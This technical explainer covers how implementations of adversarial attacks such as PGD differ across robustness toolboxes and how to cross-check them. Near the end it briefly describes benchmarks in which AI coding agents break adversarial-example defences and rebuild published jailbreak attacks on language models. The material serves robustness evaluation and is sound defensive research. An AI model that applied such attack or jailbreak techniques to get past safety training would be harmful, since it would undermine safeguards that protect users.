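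The choice of loss can matter more than the step size. Across 43 models, the version of PGD that most often performed best in Croce and Hein's tests left an average accuracy of 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.42% with the CW loss. Switching to APGD while keeping cross-entropy lowered the average only to 54.00%. The DLR loss did about as well as CW on average and failed less badly on individual models.

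No loss works best against every defence. Against defensive distillation, which makes a model extremely confident, Pintor and colleagues measured 99% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0% with DLR. Against a defence that detects adversarial examples, they measured 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR. Two toolboxes that use different losses can therefore give opposite impressions of a defence even if neither has a bug.

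### From gradient to step

The gradient's length can vary enormously from one image to another. ℓ∞ PGD removes the length by taking the sign, and ℓ2 versions usually divide the gradient by its ℓ2 length. If the code skips this normalization, a pixel with a gradient of 0.0001 and a step size of 0.01 moves by only 0.000001 per step. Fifty such steps use less than 0.2% of a budget of 0.031.

This happened in the original evaluation of the detection defence. Its developers wrote their own PGD without the sign, and when Pintor and colleagues repeated that attack, the defence kept 77% accuracy. With the sign restored and 100 steps instead of 50, accuracy fell to 1%. This result combines both changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the sign, but with gradients that small, doubling the steps alone would have achieved little.

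Without normalisation, even the batch size can affect the result. Torchattacks averages the loss over all the images in a batch, so the gradient for each image shrinks in proportion to the number of images. This doesn't change the sign of the gradient, but in code that omits the sign step, increasing the batch size from 10 to 100 would make every step ten times smaller.

Programmers don't always agree on whether missing normalisation is an error. In the CleverHans GitHub discussion *Bug in ProjectedGradientDescent implementation?*, a user asked why the toolbox's PGD didn't normalise gradients, as the code from Mądry's research group does. Another user replied that strict projected gradient descent uses the true gradient and that normalising it is a rule of thumb. They added that using a different step size for each image would have the same effect for ℓ2. The maintainers didn't settle the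 question there. The first user's premise is also doubtful for ℓ∞, because CleverHans's PGD passes each step to the toolbox's FGSM routine, and FGSM takes the sign of the gradient by definition.

Normalising the gradient is a legitimate choice for ℓ2 attacks if it is documented. But a step size of 0.2 moves the input a distance of 0.2 with normalisation and 0.2 times the gradient's length without it, so the two versions can't share settings.

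### Projection

After each step, the attack has to bring the image back within ε of the original and within the valid pixel range. Under ℓ∞, each pixel has its own upper and lower limit, so applying the two restrictions in either order gives the same result.

Under ℓ1 the pixels share one budget, and the method of projection matters. Suppose the budget is 0.4 and an image has two pixels, with values 0.9 and 0.5. A step would raise them by 0.4 and 0.2, which exceeds the budget by 0.2. The nearest change that fits the budget is 0.3 and 0.1. But the first pixel can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches 1, so clipping leaves changes of 0.1 and 0.1, and half the budget is unused. Projecting onto both limits together gives changes of 0.1 and 0.2, which are closer to the intended step. *Mind the Box* (2021) uses this combined projection in its ℓ1 version of APGD. Projecting and then clipping also stays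 within the threat model, so its results are valid, but it makes the attack weaker than it could be.

ART accepts ℓ1 as a norm for PGD, but CleverHans raises an error because its ℓ1 step would change only one pixel at a time. The CleverHans developers recommend a separate attack instead.

### Restarts, stopping, batches and precision

An attack can run several times from different random points. ART has a setting for the number of random starts, and its default of zero means a single run from the original image. The PGD functions in Foolbox 3 and Torchattacks have no such setting, so the user has to repeat the attack and combine the results image by image. Five runs of 100 steps take five times as many gradient computations as one, so if one toolbox runs the attack once and another runs it five times, their results can differ because of the extra computation as well as the code.

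Versions also differ in when they stop. Torchattacks always takes the full number of steps. *Gradient-based attacks*, in the documentation for Foolbox 2, describes a version of PGD that could stop at the first success and could search for a suitable ε and step size. Stopping early saves computation without losing any successes, but the returned image has only just crossed into a wrong class, so it is less likely to fool a second model than an image from a longer run.

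Processing images in batches sometimes changes the result for individual images, though it should not. The Foolbox developers list several differences between the Boundary Attack in Foolbox 3 and their own original code. Images in the same batch can influence each other "a bit", the code no longer uses 64-bit numbers internally, and it omits an extra check that the search has converged. These are design choices, made partly to support batching, and they mean that two versions by the same inventors may not match exactly.

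Rounding causes smaller discrepancies in PGD. CleverHans clips each image to the valid range twice per step because subtracting the original image and adding it back can introduce a small rounding error. A version without the second clip might return a pixel value slightly above 1, and a strict test would reject the image.

Two implementations may give different results even when all their visible settings match. The SecML-Torch tutorial runs ℓ∞ PGD on five images through its own code, Foolbox and AdvLib, with the same ε, step size and number of steps and no random start. The model's accuracy falls to zero with SecML-Torch's own code and with AdvLib, but to 20% with Foolbox. In a targeted attack with a larger budget, the first two succeed on all five images and Foolbox succeeds on one. The untargeted difference is a single image, but the targeted difference of four images out of five is hard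 to dismiss. The tutorial doesn't explain the gap, which could come from Foolbox or from the code that connects it to SecML-Torch. Described settings can also differ from those in the code. The tutorial's text gives ten steps for the untargeted attack, but its code sets five.

### The returned point

PGD does not make progress at every step. An image may fool the model after step six but be classified correctly again after step ten because the later steps overshot. If the code returns only the last image, the evaluator records a failure even though the attack found an adversarial example.

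Pintor and colleagues found this behaviour in the PGD code of four leading toolboxes and classed it as an implementation error. They designed automatic warning signs for six kinds of attack failure, including this one. It affected the PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX versions in CleverHans, and the NumPy, PyTorch and TensorFlow versions in ART. Because all four toolboxes behaved the same way, comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

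| Toolbox | Version with the last-point problem | Situation since |
|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 4.0.0 | Still the latest release |
| ART | 1.11.0 | Current PGD settings include no option to keep the best point |
| Foolbox | 3.3.3 | Current PGD settings include no option to keep the best point |
| Torchattacks | 3.2.6 | Code in the current documentation still returns the last point |

For ART and Foolbox the evidence is indirect, since developers could have changed the loop without adding a setting. Users can check directly by running the attack without a random start for one step, then two, and so on up to the full number of steps, with the same step size each time. On a deterministic model, this reproduces every point along the path. If a shorter run fools the model and the full run doesn't, the toolbox is discarding successes.

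How much the problem matters depends on the model. Pintor and colleagues tested 100 images per defence. One defence, k-winners-take-all, passes on only the largest outputs of each layer, so tiny changes to the input can make the model's scores jump. On this defence, 23% of the images fooled the model during the attack but not at the end. If that is a share of all 100 images, keeping those successes would alone have lowered the measured accuracy from 67% to 44%. Their full set of corrections, which also averaged the gradient over many noisy copies of the image and added steps, lowered it to 9%.

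The share of images with a discarded success was 33% for a defence that transforms each image at random before classifying it. That is more than the 32% of images counted as robust (the defence's measured accuracy), which is possible because the model can give two different answers to the same image. The 33% figure needs more caution, because some of the discarded successes may have happened by chance and would not fool the model again. An evaluator who keeps the best point against a randomised defence should test that point several times.

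Pintor and colleagues found no discarded successes on an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one. The loss rises steadily during PGD on such models, so the last point is usually also the best. The problem is most serious for defences with erratic gradients, which are also the most likely to look robust when they are not.

The fix is to check every point along the path and return the best one. Pintor and colleagues suggest wrapping the attack in a function that tracks the best point, so users don't have to wait for a new release. This adds little computation because the Torchattacks code already computes the model's output at each point to get the gradient. Only the final point needs an extra forward pass.

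"Best" needs a careful definition, however, because the published APGD algorithm returns the point with the highest loss, and under cross-entropy that point may not fool the model. Suppose a model with three classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the other two 0.30 each. The loss is 0.92, but the prediction is correct. At another point, the correct class has a probability of 0.45 and the other two have 0.55 and 0, so the loss is only 0.80 but the prediction is wrong. Code that keeps the point with the highest loss would discard this success. An implementation should therefore first select the points that fool the model and only then compare their losses. This conflict can't arise with the CW loss, which is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong.

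Versions also differ in what they return when the attack fails completely. Foolbox 2 returned no image and recorded an infinite distance. AutoAttack returns the original image, which is harmless when evaluators test the model they attacked. But if they use the returned images to attack a second model, that model receives unaltered images and looks more robust than it is.

An implementation can reasonably return the last point. The formula that Mądry and colleagues published defines the step from one point to the next but includes no comparison between points, so code that returns the last one follows the original algorithm. In adversarial training, developers want images with a high loss whether or not they fool the model, and the last point usually works for that. Some developers let the user decide. In ARES, another robustness library, THU-ML's *Source code for ares.utils.adv* includes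 a "use_best" option for PGD, which is off by default.

Returning the attack's last point is a legitimate design choice in a training tool, but in an evaluation it should count as an error, even when the code follows the published formula exactly. Robust accuracy depends on whether any permitted change fools the model. Once an attack has found such a change, the model is not robust on that image, even if the last point does not fool it.

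## How is a cross-check between toolboxes carried out?

Two correct implementations of an attack can have different default settings, so an evaluator who runs both with their defaults may learn that the results differ but not why. A useful cross-check first removes the known differences, so any remaining disagreement is more likely to come from the code.

### Fix the model, the inputs and the threat model

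Both versions of the attack must target the same model weights. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers who propose a defence to release the exact trained model they evaluated, because results on a different one may not be comparable. Training the same network again produces a model with different weaknesses, so the evaluator should record a checksum of the weights file. The model should include its own preprocessing and run in evaluation mode, which turns off random processes meant only for training.

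The evaluator then saves the test images and their true labels, and gives each image a fixed identifier. Cinà and colleagues use a hash, a short code computed from the image, so that results stay matched to their images even if a toolbox processes them in a different order. The evaluator records the norm, ε, the valid pixel range and the attacker's goal, and marks the images that the model misclassifies before any attack.

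Foolbox 3, ART, CleverHans 4 and Torchattacks all accept a PyTorch model without conversion. If a toolbox needs another framework, the evaluator has to rebuild the model in that framework and copy the weights. The copy can be wrong if the two frameworks store image dimensions in a different order or pad image edges differently.

To confirm that a model was ported correctly, the evaluator should compare logits as well as predictions. If the copy's logits are all twice as large as the original's, every prediction matches but the cross-entropy loss and its gradient differ. The comparison should cover the original images and randomly altered images within ε, because the attack will run the model on such altered images. The evaluator must also compare input gradients, since a layer can compute the right output and still pass back a wrong gradient. Differences in the last few digits are ordinary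 rounding. If the model is randomised, the evaluator has to fix its random draws or compare averages over many runs.

### Align the settings and test each version alone

Every setting should appear in the code, even if it equals the default. If one toolbox lacks a setting, such as the number of restarts, the evaluator can write a loop around the attack or record the missing setting as a known difference.

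Several of the checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend can expose a faulty attack before anyone compares it with another:

- PGD should succeed at least as often as FGSM.
- A larger ε should never lower the success rate.
- With a very large ε, the model's accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing.
- Doubling the number of steps should not noticeably raise the success rate. If it does, the attack has not converged.
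- The attack should succeed on a model that is known to be vulnerable.

Passing the last check is weak evidence, because even a badly weakened attack may succeed on every image against an undefended model. The cross-check itself needs a model that resists some of the attacks.

Each version should then run with several random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random draws. Two toolboxes usually get different starting points even with the same seed, because they may generate random numbers differently or use them in a different order. Carlini and his co-authors report that using at least ten random starting points has been effective in earlier work.

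### Equal steps and equal query budgets

Even when both versions are set to 100 steps, they may use different amounts of computation. A plain PGD step takes two queries, one forward pass and one backward pass. If version B makes an extra forward pass after each step to check whether the image already fools the model, its 100 steps take 300 queries, compared with 200 for version A. With a budget of 200 queries, B would have to stop after 66 steps. Restarts and internal searches for good settings can widen the gap much more, which is why Cinà and colleagues consider a step limit insufficient for a fair comparison.

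One benchmark wraps the model to count every forward and backward pass, and stops the attack when the budget runs out. This requires no change to the attack's code. The wrapper also keeps the best adversarial example found during the run, whatever the attack itself returns. This makes the comparison of the searches fairer, but it hides cases where an attack returns its last point instead of its best one, which still affects people who use the toolbox directly. An evaluator can detect these cases by saving both the returned image and the best one.

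Running both toolboxes for the same number of steps is better for finding bugs, because two correct versions of the same algorithm should then follow nearly the same path from the same start. An equal query budget is better for choosing the more efficient toolbox. Neither limit is appropriate for estimating robust accuracy. The evaluator should instead keep adding steps until more steps no longer strengthen the attack, because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

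### Recheck the saved images

If a toolbox uses the wrong units for ε, its reported successes may also be wrong. The evaluator should therefore save every returned image, run it through the original model, and use code from neither toolbox to check the predicted label, the norm of the change, and the smallest and largest pixel values. An attack on an image counts as successful only if the prediction is wrong and the change is within the threat model.

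The images should be saved as floating-point numbers, because an 8-bit image file rounds each pixel to the nearest grey level, which can undo an attack that only just succeeded. The norm check needs a small tolerance for rounding errors, chosen in advance. For pixel values from 0 to 1, a tolerance of 0.000001 is enough and still catches an excess of one grey level (about 0.004).

If the attack ran on a ported model, a few images near the border between two classes may fool the port but not the original. A large number of such images means the port is faulty.

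### Compare the results image by image

Suppose two versions of PGD attack the same 1,000 images. After the recheck, version A leaves 520 images robust and version B leaves 490, for robust accuracies of 52.0% and 49.0%. Matching the results by image gives more information than these totals alone.

| | Robust under B | Not robust under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust under A | 470 | 50 | 520 |
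| Not robust under A | 20 | 460 | 480 |
| Total | 490 | 510 | 1,000 |

B alone breaks 50 images and A alone breaks 20. The 460 images counted as broken by both include any that the model misclassified from the start.

Under the per-example worst case, the counting rule that Croce and Hein applied with AutoAttack, only the 470 images that resist both versions are robust. The worst-case robust accuracy is therefore 47.0%, lower than either version's own result. If $c_a(x)$ is 1 when the model still classifies image $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise, then for $n$ images

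$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \min_a c_a(x) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_x c_a(x).$$

The left side is 47.0% here and the right side is 49.0%. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the left side, although they note that the two are often very close in practice.

The three-point gap between A and B might be an accident of which images are in the test set. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the 930 images on which the versions agree and uses only the 70 on which they differ. If neither version were stronger, each of those 70 images would be equally likely to fall on either side, and the split would be close to 35 and 35. The test statistic is

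$$\frac{(50-20)^2}{50+20} = \frac{900}{70} \approx 12.9.$$

If the versions were equally strong, a value this large would occur about three times in 10,000. If the two accuracies were treated as results from separate samples, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.2 points, and a gap of three points could easily be due to chance.

### Why repeated seeds are still necessary

McNemar's test doesn't measure how many of the 70 disagreements come from the code and how many from the random starts. Suppose 80 of the images are borderline, so a single run of either version has a one-in-two chance of breaking each of them. On average, both versions break 20 of these, both fail on 20, A alone breaks 20 and B alone breaks 20. Suppose B also reliably breaks 30 other images that A never breaks. B alone then breaks 50 images and A alone breaks 20, as in the table.

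In this case, A has found nothing that B would miss with another seed. One run of B leaves 40 borderline images robust, and a second run would break about half of them, so two runs of B would also give a worst-case robust accuracy of about 47.0%. To find out whether a second toolbox adds anything, the evaluator has to compare it with extra runs of the first.

Running each version with five seeds helps to separate the effect of chance from differences in code or settings. If B breaks an image in all five runs and A never does, the code or settings are the likely reason. If each version breaks it in two or three runs, the image is borderline. Comparing two runs of A with different seeds shows how much disagreement chance alone produces. In this example, about 20 images would be broken only in the first run and about 20 only in the second.

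Repeated seeds also help because McNemar's test assumes that results on different images are independent, which may not be true. A toolbox may draw one random pattern and add it to every image in a batch, so an unlucky pattern could weaken the attack on many images at once. This is an unlikely explanation for the gap if A's robust count stays between 516 and 524 over five seeds and B's stays between 486 and 494, but a plausible one if A's count ranges from 485 to 525. Pooling five runs on 1,000 images as if they were 5,000 separate images would be a mistake, because repeated results on one image are closely related.

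### Interpret the outcome

Two versions agree if they differ on no more images than two runs of the same version with different seeds. Equal totals of robust images are not enough, since each version could leave 500 images robust and still break 50 that the other misses. Agreement makes it less likely that only one version contains a mistake, but it doesn't rule out a mistake that both contain or a defence that defeats both.

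If B alone breaks 50 images and A alone breaks none or almost none, A's search must be weaker on this model, because the recheck has removed invalid images. The cause may be an error, a setting the evaluator failed to align, or a smaller query budget. B's result is the better estimate of robust accuracy in each case, but the evaluator should find the cause before calling A faulty.

When each version breaks many images that the other misses, and more seeds don't remove the difference, the searches are probably covering different parts of the permitted region, perhaps because they use different losses or starting points. In that case, neither result is close to the true robust accuracy, and even the worst case over both may fall further with a third attack. Carlini and his co-authors advise checking what the inputs broken by only one kind of attack have in common, if anything, and why the other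 attack fails on them. Their advice concerns black-box attacks that succeed where white-box attacks fail, but it applies equally here.

### Trace a disagreement to its source

To find the cause, the evaluator picks a few images on which the versions consistently differ and compares the two runs stage by stage.

1. Start both versions from the same point, either by turning off random starts or by supplying a saved starting image.
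2. Compare the logits and the loss at that point. If the logits match but the losses differ, the versions use different loss functions or different labels.
3. Compare the first gradients. Opposite signs suggest that one version confuses targeted and untargeted attacks. A constant ratio equal to the batch size suggests that one version averages the loss over the batch and the other adds it up.
4. Compare the first step. Under ℓ∞, every pixel with a nonzero gradient should move by the step size, unless a limit stops it. If all the moves are too small by the same factor, the likely cause is a mistake in the units.
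5. Continue until some pixels reach the limit of ε, and compare the projected images.
6. Compare the returned image with the points along the path.

The place to look for the cause of a mismatch is the earliest stage where the versions differ. Their final images are much less informative, because tiny rounding differences can grow. If one version computes a gradient of 0.000000001 for a pixel and the other computes −0.000000001, taking the sign makes them move the pixel in opposite directions. With a step of 2 grey levels, the two images then differ by 4 levels at that pixel, and their next gradients will differ too.

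### What AI coding agents can do

AI coding agents, language models that write, run and correct code, can now produce a second implementation with little effort. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on a closely related skill, breaking published defences against adversarial examples. Their strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of the defences written as course exercises but only 37% of those from real research code. The best single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% and 30% respectively.

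In the earlier, March version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave each agent four tasks in order: run the model, obtain usable gradients, write FGSM and extend it to a multi-step attack. On 51 real-world implementations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first task for 31, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it had usable gradients. With some randomised defences, the agent had a correct copy of the model but didn't recognise it, because the outputs never matched exactly.

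Old software was a particular obstacle. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. The agents' results come from 2025 models, so they probably understate what agents can do now. The benchmark's developers also had trouble, and could run the code from only 46 of the 211 defence papers with public code, mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions.

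*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests reimplementation more directly by using agents to rebuild 30 published attacks that make language models ignore their safety training. One model planned each implementation, another wrote it and a third checked it, and the process took 28 minutes on average. The new versions' success rates were on average only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. The typical gap was larger, at 5.7 points, and individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20, but the positive and negative gaps largely cancelled out in the average. Part of the agreement also comes from an agent revising versions that fell more than ten points short of the published result, but not versions that did too well.

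Fang and colleagues also compared versions written from the paper alone with versions written with access to the original code. Across five attacks, the average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, while the papers had reported 77.0%. The five included some of the attacks with the largest gains over their published results, so the usual benefit of having the code may be smaller. Still, an agent's clean-room version can be weak because the paper leaves out details, so a toolbox is not necessarily wrong if it breaks more inputs than that version does.

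Reproducing a whole evaluation is harder. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce one result from each of 100 papers from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. The best success rate was 41% for papers with code, data and trained weights, 27% for papers without weights and 15% for papers without code. The study didn't include the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the best agents may do better. Recent agents score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, an older benchmark limited to papers whose code is known to run.

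In Salunkhe and colleagues' study, the most common agent error was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, which happened in 63 of 400 runs. Lack of computing time was rarely the problem, since failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average. An evaluator who assigns a second version to an agent should therefore require the agent to show matching logits, gradients and first steps before it runs the full attack.

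### Are versions written by one model independent?

The evidence suggests that failures in LLM-generated code are not independent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 contest problems. Programs from the same model were more alike than programs from different models, and they failed on the same tests more often. The overlap in failures was greatest on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

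The researchers then combined five programs by majority vote and measured the gain in reliability as a share of the gain that independent programs would have given. The share was 0.44 when the programs came from different models and 0.24 when they came from a single model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so asking one model for a "different" version is a poor substitute for using another model.

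Programs written by different models can still share mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers had independently written the same missile-defence program. They had agents built on 23 models write it in three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many programs wrongly computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Other shared failures arose where the specification was ambiguous, and attack papers are often ambiguous too.

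Voting among three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of the original average came from one very poor program, and many groups of three still failed on 419 inputs because at least two of their programs had the same fault. Ron and colleagues tested only one program for each combination of agent, model and language, so their experiment doesn't measure how similar repeated attempts by one model would be.

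Neither experiment involved adversarial attacks, where independence may be even harder to achieve. The code for PGD has been public for years, and a model's training data probably includes several toolboxes' versions. An agent that receives only the paper may still reproduce a toolbox's mistake from memory. Agents also rely heavily on existing attacks when they design new ones, and in *Claudini* (2026) two agents from different developers arrived at the same idea.

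These shared errors do less damage in a cross-check than in a majority vote, because a successful attack can be verified. If four versions fail on an image and a fifth finds a valid adversarial example, the fifth is right. Adding a version written by an agent can therefore lower the worst-case robust accuracy but can't raise it, even if the version is weak. The danger is that several versions with the same fault agree with one another. Using models from different developers, withholding the toolbox's code and recording the first result before any adjustment all reduce that risk, but a person still has to compare the agent's code with the published algorithm.

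## How much do published implementations of the same attack differ in strength?

The broadest evidence comes from AttackBench, in which Cinà and colleagues tested implementations of 20 attacks from Foolbox, CleverHans, AdvLib, ART, Torchattacks and DeepRobust, along with the inventors' own code where available. Some versions of the same attack received identical scores, while others differed by more than 60 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The benchmark's rules may account for part of the largest gaps.

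### How AttackBench tests an attack

Cinà and colleagues ran only untargeted attacks, on nine image classifiers. Five classifiers were for CIFAR-10: an undefended network, one with a certified defence, two adversarially trained networks, and one with the k-winners-take-all defence, which masks its gradients. The other four were for ImageNet, and three of them were adversarially trained. The tests used the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet images.

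They kept each version's default settings and allowed at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 steps of plain PGD. They made an exception for Carlini–Wagner because most versions run several searches of 10,000 steps by default. The query-counting wrapper described earlier enforces the limit and saves the successful image that is closest to the original, so a toolbox is not penalized for returning its last point instead of its best one.

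The benchmark runs fixed-budget attacks such as PGD at ten values of ε to narrow down the smallest that works. Under ℓ∞ it starts at one grey level and doubles ε until the attack succeeds. If the first success is at 4 levels, the smallest working ε lies between 2 and 4, so the remaining runs try 3, then 2.5 or 3.5, and so on. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each gets about 200, enough for about 100 steps of plain PGD.

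The paper's total of 102 implementations counts the same code separately for each norm: 6 versions under ℓ0, 21 under ℓ1, 42 under ℓ2 and 33 under ℓ∞. Running all 102 on five CIFAR-10 models makes 510 experiments, and running a selection of 35 on four ImageNet models adds 140, for a total of 650. The paper gives a total of 815, so the size of the study is unclear, though this doesn't change any individual score.

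### The optimality score

For each image $x$, let $d_a(x)$ be the size of the smallest successful change that attack $a$ found. If the model already misclassifies the unaltered image, $d_a(x)$ is zero, and if the attack failed, it is infinite. The accuracy curve $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$ is the share of images with $d_a(x) > \varepsilon$. It starts at the model's accuracy on unaltered images and falls as $\varepsilon$ grows. A stronger attack makes it fall at smaller $\varepsilon$.

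To estimate the best possible result, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. The curve drawn from these distances is the lower envelope, and it gives the per-example worst case at every ε. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the point where the envelope reaches zero, $A_a$ the area under the attack's curve up to that point, and $A_*$ the area under the envelope. The attack's local optimality on the model is

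$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_*}.$$

The product $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0$ is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds. Such an attack scores 0, and an attack that matches the envelope scores 1. The published formula has $\rho(\varepsilon_0)$ in place of $\rho(0)$, but the accompanying text makes clear that this term is the accuracy on unaltered images.

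Suppose a model classifies 90% of unaltered images correctly and the envelope reaches zero at ε = 0.1. The box has an area of 0.09. If the area under the attack's curve is 0.045 and the area under the envelope is 0.03, the score is

$$\frac{0.09 - 0.045}{0.09 - 0.03} = 0.75.$$

The area under a curve equals the average distance over all images, with any distance above $\varepsilon_0$ counted as $\varepsilon_0$, so 75% is not the share of images that the attack breaks. Over the initially correct images alone, the average distance is 0.05 for the attack and about 0.033 for the envelope, so the attack's changes are on average about 50% larger than the smallest known ones.

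Global optimality is the average of an attack's local scores over all the models for one dataset. The scores below are percentages.

### Where versions agree and where PGD differs

FGSM involves few implementation choices, and its versions agree almost perfectly. In the extended version of the paper, Cinà and colleagues list ℓ∞ FGSM from five toolboxes. All five score 56.2 on the undefended CIFAR-10 model and match one another on the other models listed. A reimplementation can also need less computation without being weaker. On the certified model, the original code for a trust-region attack made 689 forward passes per image and AdvLib's version made 92, yet both scored 88.1.

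PGD involves more choices, and its versions differ more. The table shows their ℓ∞ scores on four of the CIFAR-10 models.

| Toolbox | Undefended | Certified | Adversarially trained | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.9 | 94.2 | 97.3 | 81.9 |
| ART | 77.4 | 95.0 | 85.3 | 86.6 |
| DeepRobust | 86.0 | 94.7 | 85.4 | 81.7 |
| Foolbox | 95.4 | 93.4 | 96.5 | 76.0 |
| Torchattacks | 88.6 | 94.5 | 85.1 | 80.9 |

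No toolbox is best on every model. ART has the lowest score on the undefended network and the highest on k-winners-take-all, where Foolbox has the lowest. On the certified model, all five scores are within 1.6 points of one another.

Default step sizes are a likely reason for the gaps on the undefended model, where tiny changes are enough to cause errors. ART's default step of 25.5 grey levels is far too large for a budget of one or two levels, and the Torchattacks step of two levels is too large for the smallest budgets, but Foolbox's step shrinks with ε. An evaluator who uses one ε and sets the step size by hand would probably see much smaller differences.

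The toolboxes also differ in speed. On the adversarially trained model in the table, AdvLib's PGD took 37 seconds, while the other four took 203 to 326 seconds for about the same number of passes. AdvLib is the only one of the six toolboxes that accepts a different ε for each image in a batch, which makes the search for the smallest ε much faster.

The order changes under ℓ2. The next table gives rounded averages over all five CIFAR-10 models, calculated from the individual scores in the extended paper. A dash marks a version missing from the ℓ2 results.

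| Attack | Original | AdvLib | ART | CleverHans | DeepRobust | Foolbox | Torchattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | – | – | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 | – |
| PGD | – | 55 | 82 | – | 59 | 80 | 83 |
| BIM | – | – | 23 | – | – | 88 | – |
| APGD | 93 | 91 | 72 | – | – | – | Stopped after one pass |
| Carlini–Wagner | – | 82 | 69 | 78 | – | 79 | 65 |
| FMN | 89 | 91 | – | – | – | 54 | – |
| DeepFool | 41 | – | 32 | – | – | 41 | – |

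AdvLib has one of the strongest versions of PGD under ℓ∞ but the weakest under ℓ2, so a toolbox's overall reputation doesn't reliably indicate how strong any one of its attacks is.

### Tracing the largest gaps

Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scores 90.9 and ART's version 25.6. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the default number of starts at each ε, which is five in ART and one in the original. If each run takes 100 steps, a budget of 2,000 forward and backward passes covers ten values of ε with one start but only two with five. ART's version can therefore run out of passes before the benchmark tries the smaller values.

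The low score reflects how ART uses its passes and isn't evidence of a wrong gradient or projection. At a single ε and with enough computation, an attack with five starts succeeds on at least as many images as the first start alone.

Restarts probably don't explain the whole gap. On the undefended model, ART's APGD scores 95.8 under ℓ2, close to the original's 97.9, but only 12 under ℓ1, compared with the original's 96. If the five restarts were the only cause, ART should have done badly under both norms. The original code is a version of APGD designed for ℓ1, with the combined projection described earlier, and ART's version may lack that projection. Rerunning ART with a single start would show how much each factor contributes.

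ART's Carlini–Wagner attack also uses more passes than it needs. The attack requires the gradient of the difference between two logits, which a single backward pass can compute, but ART computes the two gradients separately and subtracts them. On the undefended model, it made 475 forward passes and 1,524 backward passes. CleverHans made 1,000 of each, so it could take about twice as many steps, and it scored 95.5 to ART's 84.8. With no limit on passes, ART's extra backward passes would make the attack slower but not weaker.

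On ImageNet, the original APGD is weaker than AdvLib's, scoring 36.2 under ℓ2 and 39.1 under ℓ∞, compared with 95.9 and 97.0. Cinà and colleagues note that the original uses the cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib uses DLR. They don't claim to have shown that the loss caused the gap, and their CIFAR-10 results make that explanation doubtful, because the original scores slightly higher than AdvLib there, by about two points under ℓ2 and one under ℓ∞.

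The paper also contradicts itself on this result. Its table of the best attacks on ImageNet lists both the original APGD and AdvLib's version at 95.9 under ℓ2, but the text gives 36.2 for the original. The 60-point gap is best treated as unexplained until someone reruns the original code with both losses.

ART's BIM has the lowest average in the ℓ2 table, at 23, while ART's PGD averages 82. The two should be almost the same attack, because ART's PGD has no random start by default. The gap suggests that the benchmark ran them with different settings, perhaps even a different norm, rather than that one searches badly.

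### Foolbox at both ends of the ranking

Foolbox has some of the strongest and some of the weakest versions in the benchmark. Its BIM ranks third among ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, with a score of 94.6, and its versions of DDN and the elastic-net attack are in the top five for their norms. But three of its attacks have low scores, each for a different reason.

DeepFool is weak in every version. The original code scores 41 under ℓ2, the same as Foolbox's. DeepFool stops after a few forward passes and leaves most of its budget unused. The low score reflects the algorithm under these rules and isn't evidence of a flaw in Foolbox's code.

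The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves towards the original. Foolbox's version has an average score between 31 and 38, depending on the norm. On the undefended model under ℓ2, it made 634 forward passes and no backward passes, so it apparently never found a usable starting point. On one adversarially trained model, it succeeded on 92% of the images under ℓ∞ and scored 90.7. Its low average therefore seems to come from how it looks for a starting point, and supplying good starting images might give much better results.

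Foolbox's version of FMN (fast minimum-norm) is the strongest candidate for a real fault. It scores exactly the same as the original on all five CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞, but trails it by 26 to 48 points on all five under ℓ2. This suggests a mistake or an unsuitable default in the ℓ2 code. The two versions differ in strength even though Wieland Brendel helped to invent FMN and to develop Foolbox.

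### Crashes and a silent failure

Some versions crashed during the tests. Cinà and colleagues describe four cases:

- The original Brendel–Bethge code crashes if its starting images are not all misclassified.
- DeepFool in Torchattacks crashes on a batch in which a label equals the number of classes.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, crashes in Torchattacks under ℓ1 because the code has no case for that norm.
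- FMN in Foolbox crashes under ℓ0 during the projection.

The fifth reported problem, ART's lack of an untargeted version of the saliency map attack, is a missing feature and not a programming error. The shorter conference paper mentions five errors but describes only three.

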